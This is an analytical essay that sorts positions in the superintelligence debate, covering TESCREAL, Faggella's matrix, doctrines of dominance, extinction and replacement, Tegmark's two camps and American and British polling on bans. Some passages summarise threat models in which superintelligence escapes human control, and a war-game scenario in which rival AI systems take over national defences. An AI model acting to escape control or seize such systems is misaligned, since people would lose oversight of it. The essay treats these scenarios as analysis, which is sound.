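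Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and transhumanist, favours enhancement but wants AI research to stop. According to Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, he argues for an indefinite pause because nobody yet knows how to program a general AI that won't wipe out humanity. He has also suggested making people more intelligent so that they can solve the problem. Yudkowsky used to belong in the same category as Vita-More. Zimmer quotes his 1990s claim that "our sole responsibility is to produce something smarter than we are". He has since changed his mind about building such an intelligence, but he remains a transhumanist.

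The philosopher Émile Torres rejects both and, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent. Torres has also changed position. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres told Sirius about writing a critique of transhumanism early on. Between that critique and the current view, Torres was a longtermist.

It is harder to find anyone who wants to build superintelligence but opposes enhancing people. The roboticist Hans Moravec comes closest. When a critic asked him about the social effects of robots, he replied that humans would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". But Moravec sat on the board of the extropians' organisation, so at most he thought enhancement unimportant. The two views may rarely occur together because anyone willing to let machines replace humanity has little reason to forbid a brain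 implant. Some members of the public may well hold both, since that only takes enthusiasm for AI and unease about gene editing.

The distinction helps to explain why transhumanists disagree about superintelligence. They share a belief that people should be free to change themselves, but this doesn't settle whether anyone should be free to build a mind that could endanger everyone else. Bostrom applied different burdens of proof to the two cases. He thought a liberal democracy should normally restrict enhancement only when somebody is using it to harm another person, but that someone who wants to launch a superintelligence should have to make a strong case that doing so is safer than the alternative.

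Transhumanists were already divided over such dangers around 2000. According to Hughes, extropians generally dismissed talk of catastrophe or expected markets to deal with it. The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom co-founded, warned in its declaration that an accident or war involving advanced technology could wipe out intelligent life. But the association also said there that openness to technology works better than bans, so Yudkowsky's position goes well beyond the declaration.

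They also disagree about how much humanity loses by waiting. Thomas cites Bostrom's estimate that 10²⁹ potential lives are lost for every second that humanity delays colonising the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Despite this estimate, Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. If the future could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would waste one part in 100 million of it. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million.

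The answer is very different if only people now alive count. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 600 million deaths among 8 billion people, and would be justified only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's argument is closer to this calculation. As Brennan summarises him, people who push for delay have the blood of sick children on their hands. Andreessen also dismisses the risk of extinction, so in his view even a short delay does only harm. Neither calculation favours a delay that only lets a more reckless builder create superintelligence first.

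Zimmer's placement of the Future of Life Institute makes sense in this light. The institute's open letter asks for a ban only until certain conditions are met. Zimmer's "Up" describes the long-term future people want for life, and only "Far Up" also concerns speed. He calls Max Tegmark, the institute's president, a prominent transhumanist, and a transhumanist can want a post-biological future and still think that rushing would ruin it. So knowing that someone is on the Up side doesn't tell us how they would vote on a ban.

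### TESCREAL

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru put most of these people into a single group. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for seven ideologies:

- transhumanism;
- extropianism, which adds settling space and becoming many new kinds of mind;
- singularitarianism, the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon;
- modern cosmism, which Brennan considers nearly the same as extropianism;
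- rationalism, here meaning the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve reasoning;
- effective altruism, which uses evidence to decide how to do the most good;
- longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future.

Gebru and Torres argue that this bundle drives the race to build artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do whatever intellectual work people can. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that their case rests largely on tracing the bundle's descent from eugenics. First-wave eugenics, which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, tried to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make improvement possible within one generation. Gebru and Torres say that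 the seven ideologies descend from this tradition, share many members and wealthy backers, and promise either utopia or apocalypse. They also find the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics in the bundle, particularly in its preoccupation with IQ.

The history is relevant, but it can't show what transhumanists want today. First-wave eugenicists relied heavily on state coercion, which Bostrom rejects. Hughes reports that a neo-Nazi site joined a ring of transhumanist websites in 2000, and that the World Transhumanist Association voted in 2002 to denounce racialism. The episode suggests that transhumanist ideas could attract racists and that organised transhumanists didn't want racists in the movement.

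Brennan's main objection is that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven ideologies as though they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, for example. The label also groups Yudkowsky with Andreessen, although Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and Andreessen wants it to go faster. Brennan concedes that the two share important assumptions, such as that human minds aren't unique and that their descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would notice similar agreement between Republicans and Democrats, who both accept elections and free speech.

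Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who works on general AI holds these views, but they maintain that the ideologies still drive the race. Torres's *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (2023) traces AI's boosters and its doomers to the same bundle of ideologies. RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports Torres's view that the division between accelerationists (who want AI developed as fast as possible) and those who expect AI to cause disaster is "ultimately familial".

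This reply is fair if the question is whether humanity should aim for a posthuman future at all, since Torres rejects an aim that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share. But it doesn't help predict who will fight whom, because groups that share most of their beliefs can still fight, as Catholics and Protestants did for generations. Gebru and Torres's list of wealthy backers includes both Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Andreessen, who is among the best-known opponents of slowing AI down, so a typology that groups them together can't help forecast a conflict between them.

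### The realignment that didn't arrive

FM-2030 expected his new orbit around 2010, but left and right were then arguing about bank bailouts and austerity. Hughes's forecast was more modest, and he withdrew it in *Technopolitics is Not Beyond Left and Right After All* (Hughes, 2020), concluding that his third axis had become part of the culture wars. The 2008 recession had made inequality central again, and right-wing populists had then turned against universities, scientists and regulators. Support for science and technology had become part of being a cultural progressive, and education strongly influenced who was one.

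In the terms used earlier, Hughes thought that R² had risen, though he didn't calculate it. Some of his evidence was about work rather than enhancement. In 2016, 53% of American graduates thought technology had increased their opportunities for advancement, compared with about a third of people who had not been to college. In 2018, 38% of people with postgraduate education thought automation had helped workers, compared with 19% of those without a degree. On enhancement, Hughes cited surveys in which education strongly predicted support for gene therapies and brain-computer interfaces. But he noted that education and wealth predict attitudes to brain chips and genetic enhancement less well than attitudes to existing technologies. His third axis may therefore still partly hold for the technologies it was meant to describe.

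Even so, it never organised parties. A critic in The New Atlantis thought transhumanism too academic and too far from everyday concerns to do so, and gave the transhumanist Zoltan Istvan's presidential campaign as an example. A scientific advance also helped to calm the dispute over embryos. From 2007 scientists could turn adult human cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, which made the research less dependent on destroying embryos. Radical enhancement remained mostly hypothetical, and voters had few decisions to make about it.

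Fuller's forecast has fared little better. Rich libertarians in Silicon Valley did become more politically active, but many joined Trump's coalition alongside the traditionalists Fuller expected them to leave. Thomas calls the result "up-right". Zimmer considers it an alliance of convenience, and sees "tech" and "green" factions splitting Trump's movement and a similar division on the left. He may be right that the alliance won't last, but a quarrel inside each party is much less than a realignment and could end with both parties intact.

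Some alliances over AI cross the old political lines. Tenbarge (2026), for example, reported on a group that was recruiting Trump supporters and New York leftists at the same time. If these alliances grow, they could give politics a new axis, with Yudkowsky and Andreessen on opposite sides. That would differ from the axis the transhumanists predicted, since FM-2030, Hughes and Zimmer would all put those two on the same side.

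## Classifications of the present debate about AI

People often describe the debate about AI as a contest between "doomers" and "accelerationists", with Yudkowsky at one end and Andreessen at the other. Since 2024 several writers have proposed more detailed schemes, which sort people by the future they want, the methods they would accept, what they expect to happen, or what they think should be done. Two people can agree on one of these and disagree on the rest, so different schemes often group the same person with different people.

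### Goals and methods

Dan Faggella, who founded the market research firm Emerj, designed his Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix to replace the single line, which he thought encouraged an "us versus them" attitude. Koetsier recorded his account of it in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*. The matrix has nine cells, with three destinations as columns and three methods as rows. "Preservation" means that nobody creates anything much beyond present-day humanity, whether by strong AI or by brain-computer interfaces. "Progression" allows enhanced people and strong AI, as long as AI is mostly a tool and human values stay at the core. "Ascension" means that minds beyond human ones should eventually arise, much as humans arose from simpler life. The three methods are: strict national and international control, collaboration through treaties and bodies such as the United Nations, and open development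 without regulation.

| | 1. Preservation | 2. Progression | 3. Ascension |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Controlled | A1: strict laws forbid strong AI and brain-computer interfaces | A2: strict laws allow both, but only in the service of people | A3: governments tightly control the route to posthuman minds |
| B. Collaborative | B1: countries agree by treaty not to go beyond humanity | B2: countries cooperate to keep enhancement and AI under human values | B3: countries cooperate to bring about posthuman minds worth having |
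| C. Open | C1: no regulation, and developers choose not to go beyond humanity | C2: anyone may build tools and enhancements for human use | C3: anyone may build any kind of mind |

People are probably spread unevenly across the cells. Faggella observes that those who want preservation tend to favour control, because it is hard to see what else would stop the technology. The position in C1 would require every developer in the world to hold back voluntarily, so probably almost nobody holds it.

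Faggella puts the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio in B2 and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy near the border between A1 and A2. He puts himself in B3 "currently", but thinks humanity might sensibly spend some time in B2 first. He calls the matrix a tool for discussion and says that none of the labels are permanent. That seems right, because prominent people have changed their positions a lot. Eight or nine years before the interview, Bengio told Faggella in a poll that risk from AI wasn't worth considering. In about 2003, Yudkowsky gave up his early wish to build superintelligence, according to Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023). Anyone who uses the matrix to forecast a conflict decades away has to guess how many others will change their positions, and in which direction.

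A bigger problem for forecasting is that most people hold none of the positions in the matrix. Faggella has interviewed nearly a thousand executives and researchers, mainly about the business uses of AI, and found that most had no view on posthuman minds. Many who worked close to the technology expected their children to be enjoying the family lake house in 20 years. He suspects some of them regard the subject as science fiction and others find it too upsetting to think about.

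Faggella expects this indifference to end in a "political singularity". London Futurists, a podcast that interviewed him in March 2024, describes this as the point when the public realises that the most important political question is whether humanity should create an AI "with godlike powers" and, if so, under what conditions. This forecast is easier to test than most in this field because pollsters regularly ask voters to name the most important problem facing their country. If Faggella is right, superintelligence should one day become and remain the most common answer.

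In *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for his firm Emerj, he also argues that conflict between states will inevitably follow if some ban brain enhancement while others promote it, and some pursue superintelligence while others don't. He proposes that countries agree on which futures to aim for and monitor one another's research. "Inevitably" is too strong, since countries already have very different laws on embryo research and don't fight about them. Superintelligence might be different because one country's project could endanger or dominate the others, but then the danger comes more from the power of the technology than from disagreement about where humanity should end up.

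Faggella's own predictions about who will want what support this reading. They are plausible, but they follow from each party's interests and don't require the matrix. He expects countries and companies that lead in the technology to resist international governance and favour speed, and those without a lead to want governance and delay. He adds that powerful companies may embrace governance once it looks unavoidable, to gain an advantage over competitors.

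### Speed and succession

The matrix helps separate accelerationism, which is only about how fast AI should develop, from successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial minds to replace humanity. The two are easy to confuse, but a person can hold either view without the other.

Andreessen is the best-known accelerationist, and his complaint that delay leads to deaths assumes that human lives matter. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* notes that the list of "patron saints" in Andreessen's 2023 manifesto begins with Based Beff Jezos, the online persona of a former Google engineer who says he founded effective accelerationism. The movement calls itself a "meta-religion" and puts its faith in a "technocapital Singularity".

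Faggella is a successionist but not an accelerationist. He calls ascension "the great moral good" and hopes for a "worthy successor". His podcast, The Trajectory, has a series of interviews on which posthuman minds "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity" (*Joscha Bach*). But he doesn't think the first strong AI will automatically deserve that role, so he wants enough coordination to avoid an arms race.

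Successionism also differs from expecting to be replaced. Faggella told TechTarget that humanity will probably "fade out" soon after general AI arrives, and that people might at best arrange "a nice way of bowing out". Yudkowsky also expects superintelligence to end humanity if anyone builds it with present methods, and has spent two decades trying to prevent this. The two men disagree about whether a future without people could be good. Faggella reports that his friend Yampolskiy gives no weight to posthuman value, and sees his own children and their descendants as the real continuation of what matters.

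### Forecasts

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts by what they expect to happen. It collects published statements, mostly from primary sources, and finds that they fall into three doctrines. In the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over everyone else. In the extinction doctrine, superintelligence escapes human control and people die out or permanently lose power. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many human tasks but doesn't overturn the basic economic and military order.

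The doctrines differ on whether AI will be powerful enough to overturn that order and whether its operators will be able to control it. Supporters of the replacement doctrine think AI won't be that powerful. Supporters of the dominance doctrine think the operators will be able to control it, while supporters of the extinction doctrine think they probably won't.

The argument for dominance has three steps. First, AI systems take over AI research, which speeds up progress and widens even a small lead until rivals can't catch up. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, such as coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Finally, it shuts down every other AI programme by using these capabilities or threatening to. Amadori and colleagues call the leader's position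 a decisive strategic advantage, and they have separately modelled how states might come to fight over it.

The two questions leave out at least one serious possibility. Superintelligence could transform warfare and the economy without anyone coming to dominate, because several countries got it at about the same time. Someone who expects this rejects all three doctrines. The replacement doctrine is also very broad, as Amadori and colleagues acknowledge, and its supporters range from highly optimistic to pessimistic.

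They also concede that the doctrines overlap and that many experts hedge between them. This is to be expected when people assign probabilities to outcomes. Suppose one expert gives dominance 40%, extinction 35% and replacement 25%, and another gives them 35%, 40% and 25%. A researcher who classifies each expert by the outcome they think most likely would put the two in different doctrines, even though they agree almost completely. The first expert would be grouped with someone who is 95% sure of dominance, despite having more in common with the second expert.

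In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University Press article about the future of war, Zweibelson (2026) also sorts people by forecast, into three "AI tribes". Boomers think AI will hit a limit and remain a useful tool under human control. Doomers expect a catastrophe, either because AI turns on humanity or because an authoritarian state gets it first. Groomers think nobody can stop strong AI but that careful management could lead to a paradise. Zweibelson calls the tribes a provocative metaphor and says they cover most informed opinions, though many others exist.

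"Boomer" has two meanings in this debate. When people ask Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute whether he is "a boomer or a doomer", they mean someone who wants to speed AI up, whereas Zweibelson means someone who doubts that AI will get very far. The doomer tribe also combines two of the doctrines. A person who fears that China will dominate the world with superintelligence may want America to go faster, while a person who fears that any superintelligence will kill everyone wants both countries to stop.

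Some people also hold views from more than one tribe. Zweibelson says Elon Musk speaks for both the doomers and the groomers, and that Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, expects 15 years of hell followed by heaven if humanity survives. The boomers' position has become harder to defend. Zweibelson wrote in February 2026 that they could still stand "somewhat comfortably" because the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, was 44.4%. By November, Anthropic had reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

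Zweibelson forecasts a "phantasmal war" that machines would fight beyond human awareness. It would do its worst damage by destroying social cohesion and people's shared sense of reality. In his opening scenario, the United States and China both have strong AI by 2027. In May 2030 the American system takes control of all US defences, and the Chinese system responds within 12 hours. Neither is allowed to harm people directly, so they destroy each other and all advanced technology, leaving humanity with seventeenth-century technology and no knowledge of who won.

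The tribes have almost nothing to do with the war in Zweibelson's scenario, which starts because two states have rival machines and one machine calculates that the other is about to attack. It would happen the same way if every American and Chinese citizen were a groomer. So although Zweibelson writes of "warring AI tribes", his typology does not support his forecast of war.

### To race or not to race

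*Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) divides people who consider themselves part of the AI safety community into two camps by strategy. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", because its members think somebody is bound to build it and their own company or country would do so more responsibly. Camp B says "don't race", because the result could be uncontrollable or could lead to tyranny or extinction.

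Tegmark based the division on conversations and two public statements. Supporters of both camps signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Tegmark then invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign the October 2025 letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and none did. He also says that Camp A tends to support voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts have approved them.

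However, not signing is a poor test of whether someone belongs to Camp A. An employee of a top company told Tegmark that he would have signed if he hadn't feared for his career. An OpenAI employee wrote in the comments that the letter was too vague and that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. Another commenter had signed in 2023 and liked the 2025 demand for safety, but objected to making the decision depend on public support. None of the three gave wanting to race as their reason.

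The camps may also differ more in how much they trust others to stop than in their values. Consider two people who both value a worldwide halt at 1, a careful developer winning the race at 0.5, and a reckless one winning at 0. Each estimates p, the chance that everyone else will hold back if a careful developer does. Holding back has an expected value of p and racing is worth 0.5, so holding back is better if p is above 0.5. Someone who puts p at 0.4 joins Camp A, and someone who puts it at 0.6 joins Camp B. A treaty with reliable inspections could raise the first person's estimate enough to move them to Camp B. Some people already combine the two strategies. One commenter wanted to pursue global coordination, prepare for a world in which it fails, and not ask a relatively responsible developer to stop alone.

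Other objections were about the effect of asking people to pick a side. Raemon, a commenter who thought the distinction was important, worried that the title would lead people to treat the groups as real and would increase polarisation. In a later exchange under Tegmark's post, someone argued that two incompatible strategies don't imply two groups, and that the community consists of confused people in a complicated situation who disagree about a policy and could still change their minds.

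Defenders of the post replied that the vaguer alliance had obscured a disagreement on which everyone's life might depend, and that people sometimes have to fight for what they want. This is a good argument for stating the disagreement clearly but a weaker one for dividing people into sides, since, as another commenter pointed out, one can argue against racing without worsening the division, and insulted people tend to hold their views more firmly. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to the post, also calls Tegmark's framing counterproductive, but replaces his two camps with two plans.

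The labels changed how at least one person saw themselves. A person who shared Tegmark's post on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded that most of the movement's money and influence was in Camp A, on "the wrong side of history", and for that reason no longer identified with the movement. One case doesn't establish a trend, but a classification might begin to create opposing groups in this way.

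### What each type wants from governments

The four main demands people make of governments about superintelligence are to ban it, to allow it only under certain conditions, to win a race against other countries to build it, and to leave its development unregulated.

| Demand | Types that fit it best |
|---|---|
| A ban | Faggella's A1 and B1; believers in the extinction doctrine |
| Building only under conditions | Faggella's A2, A3, B2 and B3; much of Tegmark's Camp B |
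| A national race | Believers in the dominance doctrine; those in Tegmark's Camp A who worry most about China |
| Free development | Faggella's C2 and C3; accelerationists |

Camp B includes people who want a permanent ban and people who would build superintelligence once it met agreed safety standards. The two groups can work together for now because nobody has met such standards, but they will disagree as soon as a company persuades regulators that it has. Believers in the dominance doctrine could split too. Some hope that a coalition of democracies can first take the lead and then offer China access to the benefits if it agrees not to build superintelligence itself.

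In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) examined how such demands follow from wider stories about the future, which they call sociotechnical imaginaries. These are visions of a desirable future that a group shares, expresses in public and builds into institutions. The researchers chose three groups by their assessment of risk and one manifesto from each. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) represents those who fear extinction, Andreessen represents the accelerationists, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by Timnit Gebru, represents critics of AI's present harms. They compared the texts on the future each group hopes for, who has power and who benefits, the role of science and technology, and how far people can still choose.

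The governance demands differ accordingly. MIRI wants international action to halt or strictly control development, and an "off switch" in case it is needed. Andreessen sees regulators as obstacles. DAIR wants communities that AI has harmed to help decide what gets built, and to be able to refuse harmful systems even when they would work. The list of four omits this last demand because it isn't about superintelligence. A government could satisfy it by regulating surveillance and automated hiring without deciding whether to ban superintelligence.

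Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed one text per group, which is enough to show that three coherent stories exist but not how much the members of each group disagree with one another. Because they chose the groups before they analysed the texts, they couldn't have discovered a fourth. They call the study a snapshot and leave a full taxonomy to others. They predict that each story narrows the options governments consider, because it presents AI's path as already settled. That fits Andreessen's story better than the other two. MIRI's call for a halt assumes that people can choose to stop, and according to Oldenburg and Papyshev, DAIR doesn't regard AI as inevitable.

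### Five placements in four schemes

If these typologies describe real divisions, they should group roughly the same people together. MIRI, Andreessen, Amodei, Faggella and DAIR are useful test cases because all five have stated their views publicly.

MIRI writes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals will be able to destroy us. Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem. Amodei has predicted "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027, and hopes that democracies can turn their lead in AI into a lasting advantage. Faggella expects humanity to "fade out" and wants it to have a worthy successor. DAIR's researchers imagine better futures, designed together with marginalised communities.

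| | Faggella's matrix | Three doctrines | Tegmark's sides | Zweibelson's tribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | A1, at least for now | Extinction | B | Doomer |
| Andreessen | C2 | Replacement | Neither | None fits |
| Amodei | B2 | Dominance | A | Groomer |
| Faggella | B3 | Extinction | B | Groomer |
| DAIR | No clear column | Replacement | Neither | Boomer, loosely |

Only Faggella's cell comes directly from him. The other placements are judgement calls, and a second coder could reasonably change several of them. MIRI goes under A1 because of what it wants governments to do today, but Yudkowsky is a transhumanist and might choose a different column for the distant future. Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so he takes the extinction doctrine seriously too. Andreessen gets no tribe because he neither doubts AI's potential nor wants to manage it carefully. He and DAIR get no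 side because neither belongs to the AI safety community.

Even allowing for some errors, the schemes group people very differently. No two of the five share a type in more than two schemes. MIRI and Faggella come closest, since both expect humans to lose control and both oppose a reckless race. But Faggella thinks the rise of posthuman minds is the best thing that could happen, and a MIRI supporter who wants humans to survive could hardly accept his plan. A forecaster would expect them to be allies when using the doctrines or Tegmark's sides, but not when using the matrix or the tribes.

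The doctrines group Andreessen with DAIR because both seem to expect a world that still has an economy and human institutions. Oldenburg and Papyshev treat them as rivals, which is better justified for predicting how they would respond to a bill on automated hiring. Amodei and Faggella are both "groomers", but Amodei hopes AI will strengthen democracies, while Faggella hopes it will lead to something beyond humanity.

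### Ten questions and two labels

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that labels like these leave out too much. It examines an older division between "Ethics", the label for people concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms, and "Alignment", for those concerned that AI might escape control. The two sides clashed publicly in March 2023 over a letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but some researchers objected that it distracted from harms the industry was already causing.

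Bristow and colleagues think some of the differences are real. In general, Alignment researchers take the prospect of uncontrollable AI agents much more seriously and consider everyone's interests, including those of future generations, whereas Ethics researchers give priority to people who are already disadvantaged. The two groups also come from different academic traditions. However, they agree that AI companies don't take their responsibilities seriously enough, that governments need to regulate, and that design mistakes made now will be hard to undo. Neither group is uniform. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, which sorts people by their networks and origins, finds "vast disagreement" within AI safety alone, and traces one part of the field to Yudkowsky's followers and another to the funders associated with effective altruism.

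Bristow and colleagues list nine further questions on which people disagree, such as whether AI will soon be able to do most economically useful work, whether there is really a global race, and whether openly released models will be dangerous. The question of uncontrollable agents makes ten. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so two labels seem far too crude.

However, most of those positions may have almost no adherents. Suppose that the public consists of two equal groups with opposite typical answers to all ten questions, and that each person gives their own group's typical answer 90% of the time, independently on each question. If answers are coded so that each group's typical answers all have the same sign, the correlation between any two answers is 0.64. About 93% of people would match one of the two typical sets of answers on at least eight questions,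 compared with 11% if everyone answered at random. A forecaster who knew which group someone belonged to could guess any of their answers correctly 90% of the time, so the two labels would be very useful.

The result depends on how strongly the answers are correlated. If people give their group's typical answer only 70% of the time, the correlation falls to 0.16, and only 38% of people are within two answers of either group's typical position. Surveys can determine which case is closer to the truth. But even in the first case, only about 35% of people match their group on all ten questions, so a forecaster who assumes that a self-described doomer holds every doomer opinion will usually be wrong about at least one.

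Bristow and colleagues also worry that binary labels could create the correlation between opinions that they are meant to describe. They call this ideological sorting, in which separate opinions and identities come to line up in the same opposing groups. As sorting increases, fewer people hold mixed views, and there are fewer "surprising validators", who belong to one side but can vouch for an argument from the other. Bristow and colleagues cite conflict researchers who regard sorting as a risk factor for destructive conflict, though this claim needs to be tested separately. They also give climate change and Covid-19 as examples of problems that became harder to solve once opinions on them became partisan.

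Their own example has since given some reason for optimism. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes signs that ethics researchers are coming to share safety concerns, and that safety researchers are paying more attention to social problems they used to play down. If so, the two groups have moved closer despite being described as opposing camps for several years. A common opponent may have helped, since the same post describes governments and companies as increasingly in favour of acceleration.

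## What surveys and statistical clustering find

De Garis collected some evidence on how many Cosmists and Terrans there are. After his talks, he usually asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects "despite the risk that they might decide" to wipe it out. He reports that the vote generally fell between 40/60 and 60/40, and he thought such an even split would make the conflict more bitter.

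The votes are very weak evidence of what the wider population thinks, because everyone in the room had chosen to attend a talk about artilects. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 want artilects built and the other 900 don't. If 9% of the supporters and 1% of the opponents come to the talk, the audience contains nine of each and the vote is a tie. Larger audiences wouldn't remove this bias, and matching the audience to the population by age, sex and education isn't enough to remove it either. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports that users of Prolific, a platform for recruiting survey participants, saw less risk from AI than the general public did, even after the researchers controlled for demographic differences.

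A forced yes-or-no answer also hides how strongly people feel. An audience in which everyone is wavering can split as evenly as one in which half the people would fight the other half. De Garis thought most of his listeners were highly ambivalent, so his audiences were probably closer to the first kind.

### National polls

The closest thing to a representative version of his vote is a poll of 2,000 American adults that the consultancy Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

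In the survey, 64% of respondents were "not bought in" to building superhuman AI under current conditions. They included 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it only once someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Another 16% were "bought in", meaning that they favoured development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts the "as quickly as possible" group at 5%. A further 16% were "ambiguous", and about 4% fell into none of these groups.

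If these people had been forced to vote yes or no, the yes vote could have been anywhere from 16% to 66%. It would have been 16% if only the people who were bought in voted yes, and 66% if everyone did except the 30% who said "never" and the 4% outside the groups. De Garis's wording stresses the risk, so most people who want proof of safety would probably have voted no.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition, so other polls are a useful check on its own. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 63% of Americans supported banning smarter-than-human AI in the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). In September 2026, Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters, defining superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos,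 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. In Britain, a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI found 60% in favour of a ban on smarter-than-human AI. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but all four polls, including the Future of Life Institute's, found a majority against building superintelligence, at least for now.

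Most regular pollsters ask about the pace of AI development in general. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The AIMS survey asked a similar question in 2023.

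| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | about 25% | 8% | about 3% |

The number of undecided people seems to depend on how the pollster treats them. About one in six were unsure in Pew's survey, but hardly any were in AP-NORC's. The AIMS researchers exclude people without an opinion from their agreement figures, which may be why they have reported 2023 support for a ban on sentient AI as both 62% and 69%. If a tenth of respondents had no opinion, 62% of all respondents would be 69% of those with an opinion.

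Few Americans are accelerationists by any of these measures. Between 2% and 8% think AI is developing too slowly, and 5% want superintelligence as quickly as possible. Americans do not appear evenly divided, though a small group can still matter a great deal if it includes the people who run AI companies.

The division also doesn't follow party lines closely. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly. If the two parties were the same size, party would account for only about 5% of the variation in their supporters' answers. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said neither could do a good job. In the Bryson Gillette poll, people who were not bought in had about the same ideological mix as adults overall. Those who were bought in were 66% male and 47% Republican,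 and 22% worked in technology.

Activists and researchers are much less representative, so their politics are a poor guide to the public's. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, a post from the company AE Studio, reports a 2024 survey in which more than 98% of respondents did not identify as conservative. The respondents were effective altruists and researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

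### Bans, standards and no rules

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which studies and polls on advanced AI, asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Its two publications on the poll are AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which gives a sample of 1,007, and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, which summarises the main choices:

- mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%;
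- standards beat a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%;
- a temporary ban beat no rules by 63% to 17%.

These answers limit how large the extreme groups can be. Anyone whose favourite policy was a ban should have chosen it over standards, so at most about 21% can have put a ban first and, by the same reasoning, at most about 8% can have put no regulation first. The remaining 71% or more preferred standards or didn't know. Standards could not have beaten either alternative by such a wide margin if the country were split evenly between people who most wanted a ban and people who most wanted no rules.

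The same voters could look like Terrans in another poll. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong support for a bill that includes a ban on superintelligence. The two results are compatible, because people who prefer standards may still choose a ban over nothing. A campaigner could truthfully say either that two thirds of voters back a ban or that two thirds would choose something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is closer to the milder reading, since its headline reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

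Some respondents agree with almost anything. In the AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but when asked instead whether they opposed it, 37% said they did. The two figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% of the public seem to give whichever answer the question suggests. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* still treats the results as strong support for regulation, which is reasonable because support was nearly twice as high as opposition. But a typologist who asked only one of the two questions would misjudge the number of both supporters and opponents.

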